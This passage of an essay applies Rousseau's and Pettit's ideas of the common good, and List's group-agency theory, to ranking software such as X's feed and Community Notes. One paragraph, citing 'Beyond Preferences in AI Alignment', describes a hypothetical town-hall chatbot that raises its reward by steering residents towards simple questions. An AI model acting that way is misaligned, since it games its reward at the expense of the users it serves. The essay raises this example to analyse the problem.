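The jury theorem can give the outvoted citizen evidence that she was wrong, but this does not rescue Rousseau's argument, because accepting that somebody else is probably right is different from willing what they will. A patient may believe that her five doctors know more than she does about an operation and still refuse it. If they operate anyway, they are not carrying out her will, even if their judgment is good.

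Pettit thinks that falling back on the claim that the people as a whole rule themselves abandons Rousseau's aim of protecting each individual. A people can be free of foreign rulers while a majority dominates the same minority year after year.

### A common good that limits what power can do

Pettit offers an alternative that does not require the law to express everyone's will. He argues that power need not dominate people if they share equally in a system of influence that forces that power to respect the common good. For this purpose, the common good must meet three conditions.

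A standard of the common good must limit the options without fixing a single answer. The economist Joseph Schumpeter mocked the common good because he thought it had to settle every political question, and no large society has a good that does this. The philosopher Philip Pettit agrees that none does, but a standard can exclude some laws and leave many others open.

The common good must also rest on criteria that the people themselves accept. Even if there is an objective common good, Pettit regards a government that promotes it as paternalistic and dominating when its citizens judge by different criteria, because the government is then acting on its own judgment. For the bus timetable, even perfect benefit figures would therefore not be enough, though the operator applying them cared about the town's welfare.

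Finally, people can accept these criteria implicitly, through what they do. Citizens will never all agree that a particular law is what the common good requires, but they may treat certain considerations as relevant whenever they argue about laws, even if they never call those considerations the common good. Pettit compares this with competitive prices, which serve a wish that consumers reveal by shopping around, even if they have no theory of markets.

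Like Azuma, Pettit looks to what people do as well as what they declare, but the practice that matters most to him is giving one another reasons, which he calls the acceptability game. Each person argues for a proposal using reasons that everybody can recognise as relevant, although they may weigh those reasons differently. He contrasts this with bargaining, or the "acceptance game", in which a buyer and a seller adjust their offers until they meet, and each considers only their own advantage.

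A resident who bargains over the timetable might say that his group of sixty will outvote the others unless they support A. In the acceptability game he would need a reason like "it saves the town the most travelling time". If he could say only that A is best for his own group, the others would have no reason to accept it, and Pettit expects that they would mock him for trying. When several proposals survive, people need another way to choose, such as a vote, a committee, an outside arbitrator or a coin toss. They must also be able to defend this procedure, and any method of choosing between procedures, with shared reasons.

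People may disguise their private interests as public ones. The sixty may really want shorter journeys for themselves, and talk of "saving the town time" because it sounds respectable. Pettit's answer to this problem relies partly on their wish for other people's good opinion. The disguise is also risky, since anyone who appeals to total travelling time this year invites others to use the same argument against him next year. This may restrain a group that expects to lose sometimes, but is unlikely to restrain one whose interests always coincide with the reason it gives.

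The tough-luck test is Pettit's criterion for whether such controls are strong enough. Some people will always dislike the result of a public decision, for example because an airport or a prison ends up near their home. If they have reason to think officials favoured someone else, they have grounds for resentment. A decision passes the test if those who lose can see the outcome as bad luck, as they would a natural disaster, and not as another's will imposed on them. The test concerns the reasons people have, so a survey that found no resentment would not show that a decision passes, because people might be content only because nobody had told them how the decision was made.

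### What the standards would ask of an objective function

These theories set different requirements for the software that chooses the town's timetable. The table assumes that everyone values having no buses at 0, and that residents accept one shared standard, which is that everyone should be able to reach the hospital by bus. Only timetable A fails to meet this standard.

| Standard | What the software would need | Timetables that remain |
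|---|---|---|
| A deal that benefits everyone (Runciman and Sen) | How each resident would fare under every timetable and without any deal | B and C |
| A majority's judgment | Independent answers to the question of which timetable serves the town | Whichever the majority judges best |
| The interests of citizens | One rule that binds everybody, including those who choose it | Depends on the rule |
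| Recorded wishes (Azuma) | Logs of behaviour, which officials consult | C, if the logs count boardings |
| Acceptable reasons (Pettit) | Limits that residents can defend to one another, and an accepted way to choose within them | B and C |

Runciman and Sen's standard and Pettit's both exclude D because B is better for every resident, a reason anyone can recognise. Pettit's standard excludes A only because of the assumption about the hospital. Without it, the sixty could appeal to A's total benefit of 720, and the ten might agree that this is relevant but deny that it should decide the matter. The acceptability game is therefore less reliable at excluding bad timetables than at excluding bad reasons.

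It does rule out boardings as a reason for choosing C, since no resident could recommend a timetable to the others on the ground that it makes them change buses. The town might still choose C for its benefits, but an operator who goes by the boarding count would choose it for a reason that nobody would accept.

In a ranking formula, a shared standard would often work better as a constraint than as a weight, because a large enough gain for the sixty could override a weight. Not every reason should be a constraint, since people can agree that shorter waits matter and still trade them against fares. Pettit also doesn't require officials to deliberate about each decision, and allows for "mechanical routines of choice" as long as standards from public deliberation regulate them. On this view, software could maximise a number without dominating anyone, provided that people had real control over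 the limits on it.

Choosing between B and C then requires a procedure. In a vote, C would win by 90 to 10, because the groups of 60 and 30 would both favour it. The ten may have reason to call this result bad luck if they accept majority voting and sometimes win on other issues, but not if the same ninety outvote them every year and ignore their complaints, even though every vote was fair. That is why Pettit wants individuals to be able to challenge decisions between elections. The ten could also find it easier to accept a timetable that followed their preference on some evenings, or a lottery between B and C.

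The test is harder to meet if people cannot learn why a system decided against them. A resident who loses her bus stop because of an accepted limit on costs can check whether the operator applied the same limit elsewhere. If a model removed the stop for reasons nobody can reconstruct, she can't tell whether she had bad luck or someone else was favoured.

### When people share few standards

Pettit's account depends on people having enough standards in common. Runciman and Sen point out that some conflicts about fair distribution are conflicts of principle as well as of interest. One person thinks the state should help those in need, another that it should reward merit, and each might keep that view even without knowing whether they would gain from it. Two residents could apply these principles to the hospital standard and disagree about whether someone who chose to live far from town has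 a claim to a bus.

Rousseau avoided much of this difficulty by writing about small states. Grofman and Feld cite Barry's observation that the general will could apply only in a small state with political virtue and rough economic equality. Jones (1987) concludes in *Rousseau's general will and the problem of consent* that Rousseau's theory solves the problem of consent only for small, homogeneous societies. Social media platforms serve large, heterogeneous populations.

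Estlund raises a formal version of the problem. If the common interest is a function of individual interests, some combinations of interests will have nothing in common, so the function violates Arrow's condition that a rule must work for every combination. He suggests in reply that people with such interests may not form a political community, and that one should not expect them to have a common good. Grofman and Feld accept that the public interest doesn't exist for every choice, and think it is easiest to find in general rules.

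Pettit can allow for much disagreement because he asks people only to recognise the same reasons, not to give them the same weight. He expects a working democracy to develop standards such as equality before the law, free speech, help for those in need and protection against conflicts of interest. Most people who disagree about content moderation would probably still agree that a platform should remove credible death threats and should not secretly favour its owner's friends. These limits are not trivial, since a system optimised only for engagement could breach them.

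However, the remaining disputes are often the most important. Two political camps may both accept that a feed should limit harmful falsehoods and protect free speech, yet disagree about almost every borderline post. Because they agree on the reasons but not on how to weigh them, engineers still have a wide choice of objective functions. Pettit would have people settle the matter by a procedure they all accept, but they may disagree about the procedure too, since the larger camp will tend to prefer majority rule and the smaller one a veto. He lets the series of procedures stop where nobody wants to challenge the remaining discretion, or where challenges fail under a process that all sides accept. If a divided population never reaches that point, those who lose can reasonably see the system's decisions as the will of whoever chose its weights.

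## Whether a system can hold a collective aim of its own

People who lose under a ranking formula can blame whoever chose its weights, but it would be odd to blame the formula. A sceptic might say this is because software has no aims, or at least none that concern a population as a whole. The argument would run as follows:

1. An automated decision system only optimises a function of data about individuals.
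2. A collective interest is not a function of data about individuals.
3. Therefore, no automated decision system pursues a collective interest.

Both premises are hard to defend once one asks what "optimises" and "data about individuals" mean, though they sound right for a feed that ranks posts by predicted clicks.

### What it means to say that a system only optimises

Constraints, such as the requirement that everyone can reach the hospital by bus, do not add anything up. The town's software could also let the group of ten veto changes that make them worse off. It could even require waits on one side of town to be no longer than on the other, which is a rule about a relation between people. Kloumann and Tygert think constraints usually do more to determine an outcome than any optimisation within them. That would be true in the town if no group were allowed to do worse than under the present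 timetable, D, because B would be the only alternative left.

The sceptic can still call such a program an optimiser by giving every forbidden timetable a score of minus infinity and saying that the program picks the highest score, but the same trick works for any consistent pattern of choice. Kloumann and Tygert mention a function that equals 1 for whatever actually happens and 0 for everything else. A council that debates for a year and adopts timetable B because it is fair maximises a function of this kind. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that even an "agent" that does nothing fits the description of a utility maximiser. If optimising means no more than this, premise 1 is true, but it does not distinguish software that adds up benefits from a council that deliberates about the common good.

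Kloumann and Tygert dismiss such functions as useless because one must know the result before writing the function. In a more substantial version of premise 1, designers specify a single number in advance and the system raises it. X's feed works this way, but engineers can build other systems differently. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues discuss systems with incomplete preferences, which rank some pairs of options and leave others unranked.

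Suppose the town's software leaves A and B unranked because the town has not settled how to weigh large benefits for sixty people against any benefit at all for ten. Adding one more bus to A produces a better timetable, A+, but the software may leave A+ and B unranked too. No single score can represent this, because two options must have equal scores if neither ranks above the other. A would tie with B, and B with A+, so A and A+ would have the same score, yet the software ranks A+ higher. Software like this could reject D and leave the rest of the choice to the council.

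Kloumann and Tygert also give a mathematical reason to distrust single scores. Suppose a ministry wants to estimate three unrelated averages, such as bus delays in one town, hospital waits in another and school absences in a third. It has one measurement $x_i$ of each, with normally distributed errors of the same known size. The obvious estimate of each average is its own measurement. But Willard James and Charles Stein showed in 1961 that another set of estimates has a lower expected total of squared errors, whatever the true averages are. With measurements in units of the typical error, a simple version is

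$$\hat{\theta}_i = \left(1 - \frac{1}{x_1^2 + x_2^2 + x_3^2}\right) x_i$$

If the measurements are 3, 2 and 1, the formula multiplies each by 13/14. The estimate of bus delays therefore depends on data about school absences, although the two are unrelated. Someone who cares only about the total error should accept this. But bus passengers care about the error in their own figure, which can be larger on average under the new formula. The total does not show that, and Kloumann and Tygert conclude that one number is not enough.

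### Whether a collective interest is a function of individual data

Whether premise 2 is true depends on what a collective interest is.

| What the collective interest consists in | What one would need to know | Is it a function of data about individuals? |
|---|---|---|
| The sum of interests | Each person's benefit and weight | Yes |
| A unanimous gain | Each person's benefit and the starting point | Yes, once the starting point is fixed |
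| A deal that everyone would want enforced | How each person would fare under every combination of choices | Yes, but logs of behaviour do not contain these data |
| The right answer to the question that citizens vote on | What makes an answer right | Unsettled, since votes are only evidence of the answer |
| Trust, language and other goods between people | How people stand towards one another | Only if the data cover relations |
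| Facilities that members of a community owe one another | What they owe one another, and why | No, though data can show who benefits |
| Standards that people can defend to one another | Which reasons they accept, and how they reached the decision | Not of data about benefits or wants |

Premise 2 is plainly false if the collective interest is a sum or a unanimous gain. If the collective interest is trust, the truth of each premise depends on what "data about individuals" means. If it means data about each person separately, premise 2 is true, but premise 1 is false of a system that measures who trusts whom. If it also covers relations between people, premise 1 may be true of that system, but premise 2 is false. The argument works only if both premises are true under the same meaning of the phrase, and on several of these accounts no meaning makes both true.

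The sceptic has a stronger case under accounts based on obligations and acceptable reasons. Suppose two towns have identical residents, timetables and benefits, but one town's residents chose the timetable for reasons they could all recognise, while a contractor imposed it on the other. On Pettit's view, the contractor dominates the second town, but no table of benefits would show this difference. A record of how each town decided would show it, but the ranking formulas described so far contain no information about why a town has its timetable.

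The conclusion also does not follow from the premises. Health is not a function of temperature, but a doctor who takes a patient's temperature is still pursuing the patient's health, because she chose the thermometer for that purpose and would stop relying on it if she learned that it was broken.

### The reasons behind the rule

The thermometer example suggests a stronger version of the sceptic's argument, that a system pursues a collective interest only if its rule is in place because the rule serves that interest, and would change if it stopped doing so. Suppose two towns each instruct their software to choose the bus timetable that is best for the worst-off group. One town chose this rule because its residents concluded that the bus network should be useful to everybody, while the other kept the vendor's default setting. The programs produce the same timetables for years. Then a large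 employer closes, and the rule starts to protect a route that hardly anyone needs. The first town revises its rule, and the second doesn't. The earlier timetables would not have revealed this difference.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people's preferences derive from their values and reasons. Expected utility theory covers how to satisfy preferences but not which preferences are acceptable. A rule for combining preferences is therefore a procedure, and people should judge it by how well it meets a standard rather than treat it as the standard.

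In one hypothetical example, developers ask users whether they would enjoy a chatbot that can generate copyrighted short stories, and most say yes. Giving every answer equal weight is reasonable for finding out what users would enjoy, but giving copyright holders a veto may be better for finding out what the chatbot should do, all things considered. Similarly, developers who want to know whether a response is harmful might rely more on the people it could harm, partly because those people are likely to know more about the effects. In both cases, the answers are evidence about what matters, and developers have to decide what that evidence shows.

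*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* proposes aligning each system with standards suited to its role, which the people it affects would negotiate. Where they have not reached an agreement, the paper allows designers to use standards that people *would* agree to. This is sometimes unavoidable, since no agreement covers every case, but it weakens the proposal because an operator can easily claim that everyone would have agreed to its rule, and there is no actual agreement to check the claim against.

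Kloumann and Tygert reach a similar view from law and medicine. Written laws inevitably conflict in some cases, so judges resolve the conflicts one at a time. A doctor may prioritize a patient's blood pressure over their insulin levels, or the reverse, depending on the patient's other risks. In each case, a person who understands what the rules or test results are for decides which should take priority.

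The stronger argument is therefore about where the reasons for maximising a particular number are found, not about the fact that software maximises it. In the town that revised its rule, those reasons were in the residents' minds and the council's minutes. Whether software could respond to such reasons itself depends on what it takes to have an aim. Philosophers have studied this question for organised groups, which are also not human beings.

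### How a group comes to have judgments of its own

Suppose a transport board with three members, Mary, Tom and Ana, has to vote on three claims. Claim p is that the hospital needs an evening bus, q is that the town can afford one, and "p and q" is that both are true. The board will run the bus only if it accepts "p and q".

| | p | q | p and q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tom | Yes | No | No |
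| Ana | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each member is consistent, but the board as a whole says that the hospital needs the bus, that the town can afford it, and that these are not both true. This is the discursive dilemma, which developed out of work on a similar paradox in law. To be consistent, the board must overrule a majority on at least one of the claims. Pettit describes a procedure in which members take a provisional vote on each claim and check it against earlier votes. If the votes conflict, they change one, not necessarily the latest. The board might keep its votes on p and q and run the bus, although Tom and Ana both voted against "p and q". It might instead decide that the town cannot afford the bus.

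With three premises, a group can even reach a conclusion that none of its members accepts. Suppose the board adds a claim r, that the company can find a driver, and each member rejects a different one of the three claims. Every claim then passes by two votes to one, so a board that follows its votes on the separate claims concludes that all three are true, even though each member thinks one of them is false.

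Christian List and Philip Pettit used results like these in *Group Agency* (2011) to develop a theory of group agents, which are groups organised so that they hold aims and judgments of their own and act on them. List (2021) explains in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* that a group's judgments still depend on those of its members, but that its judgment on a claim is not generally a function of what the members think about that claim. So "the board believes that the town can afford the bus" is not always shorthand for what most members believe.

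Software could detect the board's contradiction immediately. It could also resolve it with a fixed rule, such as always keeping the votes on the separate claims. But whether that rule is good depends on what the board is trying to do. If promising a bus and then cancelling it would be worse than never promising one, the members should reconsider whether the town can afford it. A program that only keeps the record consistent does not take this into account.

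### Joint commitment and shared intention

People can also act together without forming an organisation. In *Walking Together* (1990), the philosopher Margaret Gilbert argues that when two people openly express to each other their readiness to walk together, they become jointly committed to pursuing that goal as a single body. Neither can cancel the commitment alone. If one strides ahead, the other is entitled to complain, which would be strange if they merely happened to be going the same way.

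Michael Bratman explains shared activity in terms of ordinary individual plans. In *Shared Intention* (1993), he says two people share an intention to paint a house if each intends that they paint it, each intends that they do so because of both their intentions and through detailed plans that fit together, and all of this is common knowledge between them. They can have different reasons for painting, but their plans do not fit together if one insists on painting the whole house red and the other insists on blue. Bratman does not think a shared intention always creates an obligation.

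Software could be a party to a joint commitment in Gilbert's sense only if others could hold it to the commitment and its operator could not cancel the commitment alone. A timetable program that the bus company can replace overnight does not meet these conditions. The company and the council might still have a joint commitment that the program helps them keep.

Bratman's conditions look easier for software to meet, because a program could represent other people's plans and adjust its own to fit them. But the program would also have to intend that it and the others do something together, and they would have to intend the same. A navigation app that coordinates the routes of 4,000 drivers makes their plans compatible, but if each driver intends only to get to work, they have no shared intention to reduce traffic.

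*Group Agency* requires less from individual members. Its theory allows a group to be an agent even if the members do not share beliefs or desires, as *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) notes. But it requires more organisation. List argues that workers do not form a group agent by going on strike, even if they share an intention, because the individual workers are still the ones who act.

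### List's comparison of groups and AI

List argues that group agents and AI systems are similar because both can be agents without being human. For him, an intentional agent has some states that represent how things are, others that represent how it would like them to be, and the ability to act on both. These states could depend on a brain, electronics or the organisation of a group. He suggests that a group agent is a special case of AI, with people in place of computer hardware.

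List's case for taking group agents literally relies on explanation. Economists model firms as rational agents, and political scientists often model states the same way. List thinks that if they cannot make sense of what these groups do without attributing aims to them, they have a provisional justification for believing the aims are real. The argument does not extend to the people who happen to be on a street at a given moment, because attributing aims to them as a group explains nothing. The philosopher Daniel Dennett holds that anything is an agent if treating it as one reliably predicts its behaviour. List takes such successful prediction only as evidence that the three conditions are met.

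This gives a way to test the town's software. The program arguably meets List's conditions, since it stores the benefit figures, has an instruction to prefer the highest total, and outputs a timetable, but a thermostat also stores a temperature and a target. We can explain everything the program does by saying that it compared four totals and selected the largest, so attributing a concern for the town to it adds nothing. A system with the task of getting everyone to the hospital would be different if it found another route when a bridge closed and booked taxis when the drivers went on strike. Its aim would explain what these actions have in common. List thinks that some weaker AI systems are better described as advanced tools than as agents.

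Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, writing in 2024, regarded most existing AI systems as tools because they did bounded tasks and had no representation of their own place in the world. They expected general-purpose assistants to be different, and described how such an assistant could acquire an aim that works against its users. Suppose the reward for each step is $R(s,c)$, which depends on the situation $s$ and the request $c$, and the assistant maximises the total:

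$$U = \sum_t R(s_t, c_t)$$

A town hall's chatbot might score 1 for answering a simple question and 0.4 for helping with a difficult complaint. It could then raise its total by steering residents towards simple questions, although nobody wanted it to. The paper proposes a design in which the system does as well as it can on each request but has no preference about which requests it receives. According to the paper, nobody yet knows how to build this at scale. The example suggests that a system with an aim of its own is not necessarily better for the public than a tool.

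A system can have a genuine aim without being a moral agent. List reserves moral agency for entities that can judge whether their choices are right or wrong and respond to those judgments. A company can qualify if it has procedures for making and acting on such judgments, so that outsiders can challenge it with reasons. He sees no obstacle in principle to an AI system doing the same, but does not claim that any existing one does. He proposes that regulators allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if the systems, or at least their legal representatives, are fit to be held responsible.

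### Replies to List

*Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a direct reply to List, argues that this proposal is too demanding. Medical software could save many lives without ever being a moral agent, and regulators could test it and withdraw it if it proved dangerous. The reply also argues that members constitute their group, whose structure makes some of them more responsible than others for what it does, but that nobody is related to an AI system in this way. List had already accepted part of this, saying that a group's attitudes are made up of its members' attitudes, whereas designers and operators only cause an AI system's attitudes. The difference matters for collective aims because members who disagree with their group's aims can try to change them from within, while people affected by a program have to persuade whoever controls it.

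Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, objects that designers determine the beliefs and desires on which a machine bases its choices. He compares the machine to a secretly manipulated person and concludes that it is not responsible for what it does. He thinks a company can be responsible, even though it also has designers, because it acts through human members who can choose freely. He concedes that machines might be responsible too if their design were abstract enough to leave them sufficient freedom.

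This is a reason to hold the designers responsible, but it does not show that the machine has no aims. A person manipulated into wanting to protect a village still wants to protect it. If Courtenage is right, software could have a collective aim without deserving credit for it.

Other recent work questions the group agency that List treats as established. Spiegel (2026), in *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, asks whether groups really exist, and contrasts List and Pettit's theory with the anthropologist Michael Tomasello's work on how individuals synchronise their intentions. If synchronised individuals can explain everything that firms and states do, List's argument fails, because it depends on such explanations being inadequate. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) regards the agency of groups as well established in the literature but less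 certain than that of individual humans.

List later claimed that an AI system could have free will without being conscious. *The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) criticises this claim and lists his three conditions for free will as intentional agency, alternative possibilities and causal control. A person can doubt that these conditions are enough for free will and still accept that something unconscious can have an aim, as people do when they think a company literally wants to increase its profits.

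### Having an aim, being an organ and being a tool

Software can contribute to a collective aim without having it. It may be an organ of a group that has the aim, in which case the group makes some of its own decisions through the software, much as a company makes some through its accounts department. Or it may be a tool that somebody uses to carry out a decision or help make one. If software can be an organ, some group agents might be made up partly of software. At the University of Oxford's 2025 workshop *Artificial Intelligence and Collective Agency*, David Storrs-Fox gave a talk on whether a mixed group of humans and AI could be blameworthy.

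A hypothetical court with twelve judges uses software to assign each new case to one of them. People who go to court share an interest in an impartial hearing, which requires that neither side can pick the judge. At first the software goes through the judges in a fixed order, skipping anyone with a personal connection to the case. Lawyers discover that they can wait to file a case until the judge they want is next. The court notices and has its programmers replace the fixed order with a random draw. If three judges have a connection to a case, each of the other nine now has a one-in-nine chance of hearing it.

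The court had impartiality as an aim and changed the rule when it stopped serving that aim. The software did not have this aim, since it would have followed the fixed order indefinitely while lawyers exploited it. The software is an organ of the court if the court's rules make the draw the court's decision about who hears the case. It is a tool if a registrar considers its suggestion and then assigns the case as she thinks best. The same code could be used either way. But if a vendor kept the code secret and the court could not have it changed, the court's commitment to impartiality would no longer explain how the software assigned cases.

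A commercial feed can also be part of a group agent, but that agent is the company. The feed applies the company's ranking decisions millions of times a day. A group agent's aims can be entirely selfish. As List remarks, a profit-maximising firm may fit the economist's model of a self-interested agent better than any human does.

Finding out whether a company also aims at a collective interest would require looking at what it does when that interest conflicts with its revenue. Facebook's quality terms are not a clear example, because they also made users more active in the long run, so even a company that cared only about activity had a reason to keep them. A company would provide better evidence if it kept a change that benefited the public at a lasting cost to itself, and dropped the change once it learned that the public did not really benefit.

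X's feed is not an organ of the public, however many people use it, because its users do not make decisions together through it. They can still use it to serve a collective interest, as a council does when it posts a flood warning. But X would rank the warning by predicted reactions, using a formula the council cannot change.

That formula gives no reason to think that the feed aims at a collective interest. If the feed has any aim, it is to get the reactions that the company weights positively. A company could instead instruct a language model to choose posts that serve the public. Suppose the model found new ways to do this as circumstances changed, explained its choices, and revised them when people raised good objections. On List's account, there would then be a serious case that the model itself aimed to serve the public. But if the company could rewrite the instruction the next day,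 the public would still depend on the company's aims.

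## Ranking by agreement between groups that usually disagree

A company can also let its users choose what it shows, but it must then decide how to combine their judgments. If it counts approvals, the largest group of like-minded users will usually get its way. An alternative is bridging, which means selecting content or proposals approved by people who usually disagree, instead of those with the most approval. Bridging is still a form of aggregation, because the software turns records of individual approvals into one score per item, but an item can win with fewer approvals than its rival.

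The best-known example is Community Notes, which adds corrections and context to posts on X. Contributors write notes and rate each other's, and according to X a note becomes public if enough contributors "from different points of view" rate it as helpful. The company launched the programme in January 2021 as Birdwatch. According to *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025), people can join only if they have been active on the platform for six months and have a verified phone number and a clean record. Meta's *Community Notes* describes a similar feature on Facebook, Instagram and Threads as a replacement for outside fact-checkers. According to *Community Notes* (2025), a study of participation across languages, both companies use bridging to choose which notes appear.

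### How Community Notes scores a note

Contributors rate a note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, which the software records as 1, 0.5 or 0. It then fits a model that predicts the rating of note $n$ by contributor $u$:

$$\hat{r}_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

Here $\mu$ is an overall mean, and $i_u$, the rater's intercept, is high for people who call most notes helpful. The factors $f_u$ and $f_n$ place the rater and the note on a line. Their product is positive when the two are on the same side of zero and negative when they are on opposite sides. The note's intercept, $i_n$, is the helpfulness that the other terms don't account for, and X uses it to decide whether to publish the note.

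As *Rescuing Counterspeech* (2024) explains, the software looks for the spectrum of opinion that best accounts for why people vote differently on the same notes. Nobody labels contributors as liberal or conservative. A note gets a large factor and a small intercept if opinion on it divides along that spectrum, and a small factor and a large intercept if people at both ends approve of it.

A note counts as helpful if its intercept is at least 0.40 and unhelpful if it is −0.08 or below. Notes in between wait for more ratings. These thresholds come from *Birdwatch* (2022), which introduced the method, and *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) still uses them to reproduce X's core model. X has since added other conditions, including a requirement that the note's factor lie between −0.5 and 0.5, a minimum surplus of helpful ratings, and a filter on which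 raters count (Andreou and Sirivianos, *Two Fault Lines*, 2026). X also runs versions of the model for particular topics and groups, but every version places people on a single line.

The model favours agreement across viewpoints largely because of how it is fitted. The fitting procedure minimises the squared prediction errors plus a penalty on the size of each number, and the penalty is 0.15 for intercepts but only 0.03 for factors. Suppose ten contributors all rate a note as helpful, their factors are fixed at +1 or −1, and the overall mean and rater intercepts are zero. If five contributors come from each side, the note gets an intercept of 0.99. If all ten come from one side, their ratings could be explained equally well by the note's quality or by their shared viewpoint. The model then attributes five sixths of the approval to viewpoint, because factors carry the smaller penalty, and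 the note's intercept is only 0.17.

### When the note with more approvals loses

Suppose 70 raters have a factor of +1 and 30 have a factor of −1, with the same simplifications. They rate two notes.

| | Approval among the 70 | Approval among the 30 | Total approvals | Note's intercept | Note's factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note 1 | 90% | 10% | 66 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Note 2 | 65% | 65% | 65 | 0.65 | 0 |

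A "somewhat helpful" rating counts as half an approval, so 65% of 70 people is 45.5 approvals. For note 1, the intercept plus the factor must equal 0.9, and the intercept minus the factor must equal 0.1, so the intercept is 0.50 and the factor is 0.40. With 100 ratings, the penalties make almost no difference. Adding up approvals selects note 1 by 66 to 65, but bridging selects note 2.

In this example, the intercept is the average of the two camps' approval rates, regardless of the camps' sizes. A weighted head count would give the same scores if each member of the smaller camp counted two and a third times as much as a member of the larger one. Bridging therefore still adds up ratings, but it derives the weights from the pattern of disagreement instead of weighting everybody equally. In a real fit, raters are spread along the line, and the note's intercept reflects the rating the model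 predicts from somebody in the middle.

An average also lets strong support on one side make up for weak support on the other. A note that all of the 70 and 30% of the 30 approved would have an intercept of 0.65, the same as note 2. X's limit on factors would exclude only the extreme case in this example, a note that one camp approved unanimously and the other rejected unanimously. (Both notes in the table are above 0.40, but that says little about whether X would publish them, because in the real model the overall mean accounts for much of the approval.)

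The calculation resembles Rousseau's idea of removing the pluses and minuses that cancel. The partisan part of the response to note 1 is +0.40 in one camp and −0.40 in the other, and removing it leaves 0.50. Bridging also addresses his worry about large factions, because a camp gets no extra weight for its size.

In the example of the three streets, however, the cancelling left an evening bus that every resident wanted. The 0.50 for note 1 describes nobody's view, since one camp overwhelmingly approves of the note and the other overwhelmingly rejects it. Contributors also judge whether a note on a particular post is helpful, whereas Rousseau's citizens judge whether a law that will bind them all conforms to the general will. And Rousseau hoped for no factions, or many, while bridging needs a lasting division. If contributors disagreed without any pattern, every factor would be close to zero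 and the model would do little more than average the ratings, with an adjustment for lenient raters.

### Multiplying agreement across groups

Polis, open-source software for public consultations, applies a similar idea to statements that participants write. Ovadya and Thorburn (2023), in *Bridging Systems*, describe how it finds the groups. Participants agree with, disagree with or pass on a series of short statements. The software compresses each person's votes into a position on a two-dimensional map, where people who vote alike are close together, and then divides the map into between two and five clusters, choosing the number that fits best. Polis can rank statements by a score called group-informed consensus:

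$$G(s) = \prod_g \frac{a_g(s)+1}{n_g(s)+2}$$

For each group $g$, $n_g(s)$ is the number of members who voted on statement $s$, and $a_g(s)$ is the number who agreed. The added 1 and 2 pull the rate towards one half, so a group whose only vote is to agree counts as 67% agreement rather than 100%.

Without that adjustment, note 1 would score 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and note 2 would score 0.42. The note with 100% and 30% approval, which tied with note 2 when the rates were averaged, would score 0.30. Multiplication gives each group something close to a veto, because an approval rate near zero in one group brings the score near zero. The rule is therefore closer to requiring a unanimous gain, except that groups, not individuals, hold the veto.

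Ovadya and Thorburn also describe YourView, an Australian service used before the 2013 federal election. It scored participants as well as what they wrote. Participants gained credibility when people who disagreed with them on an issue supported their comments. For each policy proposal, YourView reported both the plain percentage in favour and a "Public Wisdom" percentage that gave the most weight to the most credible participants.

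### Coverage, speed and manipulation

Andreou and Sirivianos refitted the basic Community Notes model to X's public data from June 2026, which contained 212.9 million usable ratings by 1.07 million contributors. X had published 10.85% of the 2.33 million notes with at least five ratings. The rate was 27% for notes about scams, compared with 9% for COVID-19 and vaccines, 7% for elections and 6% for Israel and Gaza. The difference is unsurprising because the rule requires agreement across a political divide, and people on both sides dislike fraud but rarely agree on the subjects that divide them. Corrections are therefore scarcest where political disputes are most intense. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2026) raise the same concern in the title of their study, *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, which examined 1.9 million notes using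 data on political ideology in 13 countries.

The system is supposed to withhold poor notes, so a low publication rate is not a fault in itself, but some notes go unpublished because too few people rate them. *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) found that 87.9% of about 30,000 notes on health never left the "needs more ratings" category. X published only 7.76% of Greek notes, which had a median of 19 ratings, compared with 37 for all notes. When Andreou and Sirivianos adjusted for the number of ratings, the Greek publication rate rose to 11.68%, which is statistically indistinguishable from the overall rate. Of the ten language communities they studied, only Hindi remained below the overall rate after this adjustment. The main problem in small languages therefore seems to be a shortage of raters rather than the scoring rule.

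The shortage is getting worse. *Community Notes Across Platforms* (2026) reports that the number of submitted notes grew 1.59 times between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, while ratings per note fell by 35%. Language models now write many of the notes, but contributors still have to rate them. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) implies that 59% of posts with a helpful note have at least one written by AI. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) reports that the share of notes reaching helpful status had already been declining since May 2024.

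Waiting for both sides also takes time. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) found that notes took an average of 21.7 hours, and a median of 6.2 hours, to reach helpful status after they were written. For misleading health posts, the median wait was 10.4 hours for someone to write the first note and another 7.2 hours for a verdict. Many readers will have seen such a post by then. Andreou and Sirivianos cite research showing that notes reduce resharing once published, and *Community Notes* cites early evidence that notes with helpful status tend to be accurate in at least some domains.

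Because a note needs support from both sides, it is hard for one camp to publish a misleading note but easier for it to block an accurate one. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) simulated raters who coordinated to vote down helpful notes of one political leaning. When they made up about 20% of all raters, the system published none of the targeted notes, while other notes were unaffected. Coordinating a fifth of all contributors would take a very large number of people, but half of all notes have 37 ratings or fewer, so a campaign against a single note might need only a few.

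The Columbia Journalism Review describes one such campaign. A note on a false story about Jacqueline Kennedy reached helpful status about three hours after it was proposed. The account behind the post then asked its Telegram channel's more than 160,000 subscribers to rate the note as not helpful, and the note lost its status after about a day. The timing suggests that the appeal had an effect, although ordinary raters may also have changed the result. Researchers found at least twenty similar appeals by that channel and another one.

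Honest raters can also weaken the system if it rewards them for guessing the outcome. *Auditing the Auditors* (2026) finds that raters in the minority move towards the majority when their standing depends on matching past results. Agreement between camps is then less informative, because some raters who seem to agree with the other camp have only learned which ratings the software rewards.

### Experiments with whole feeds

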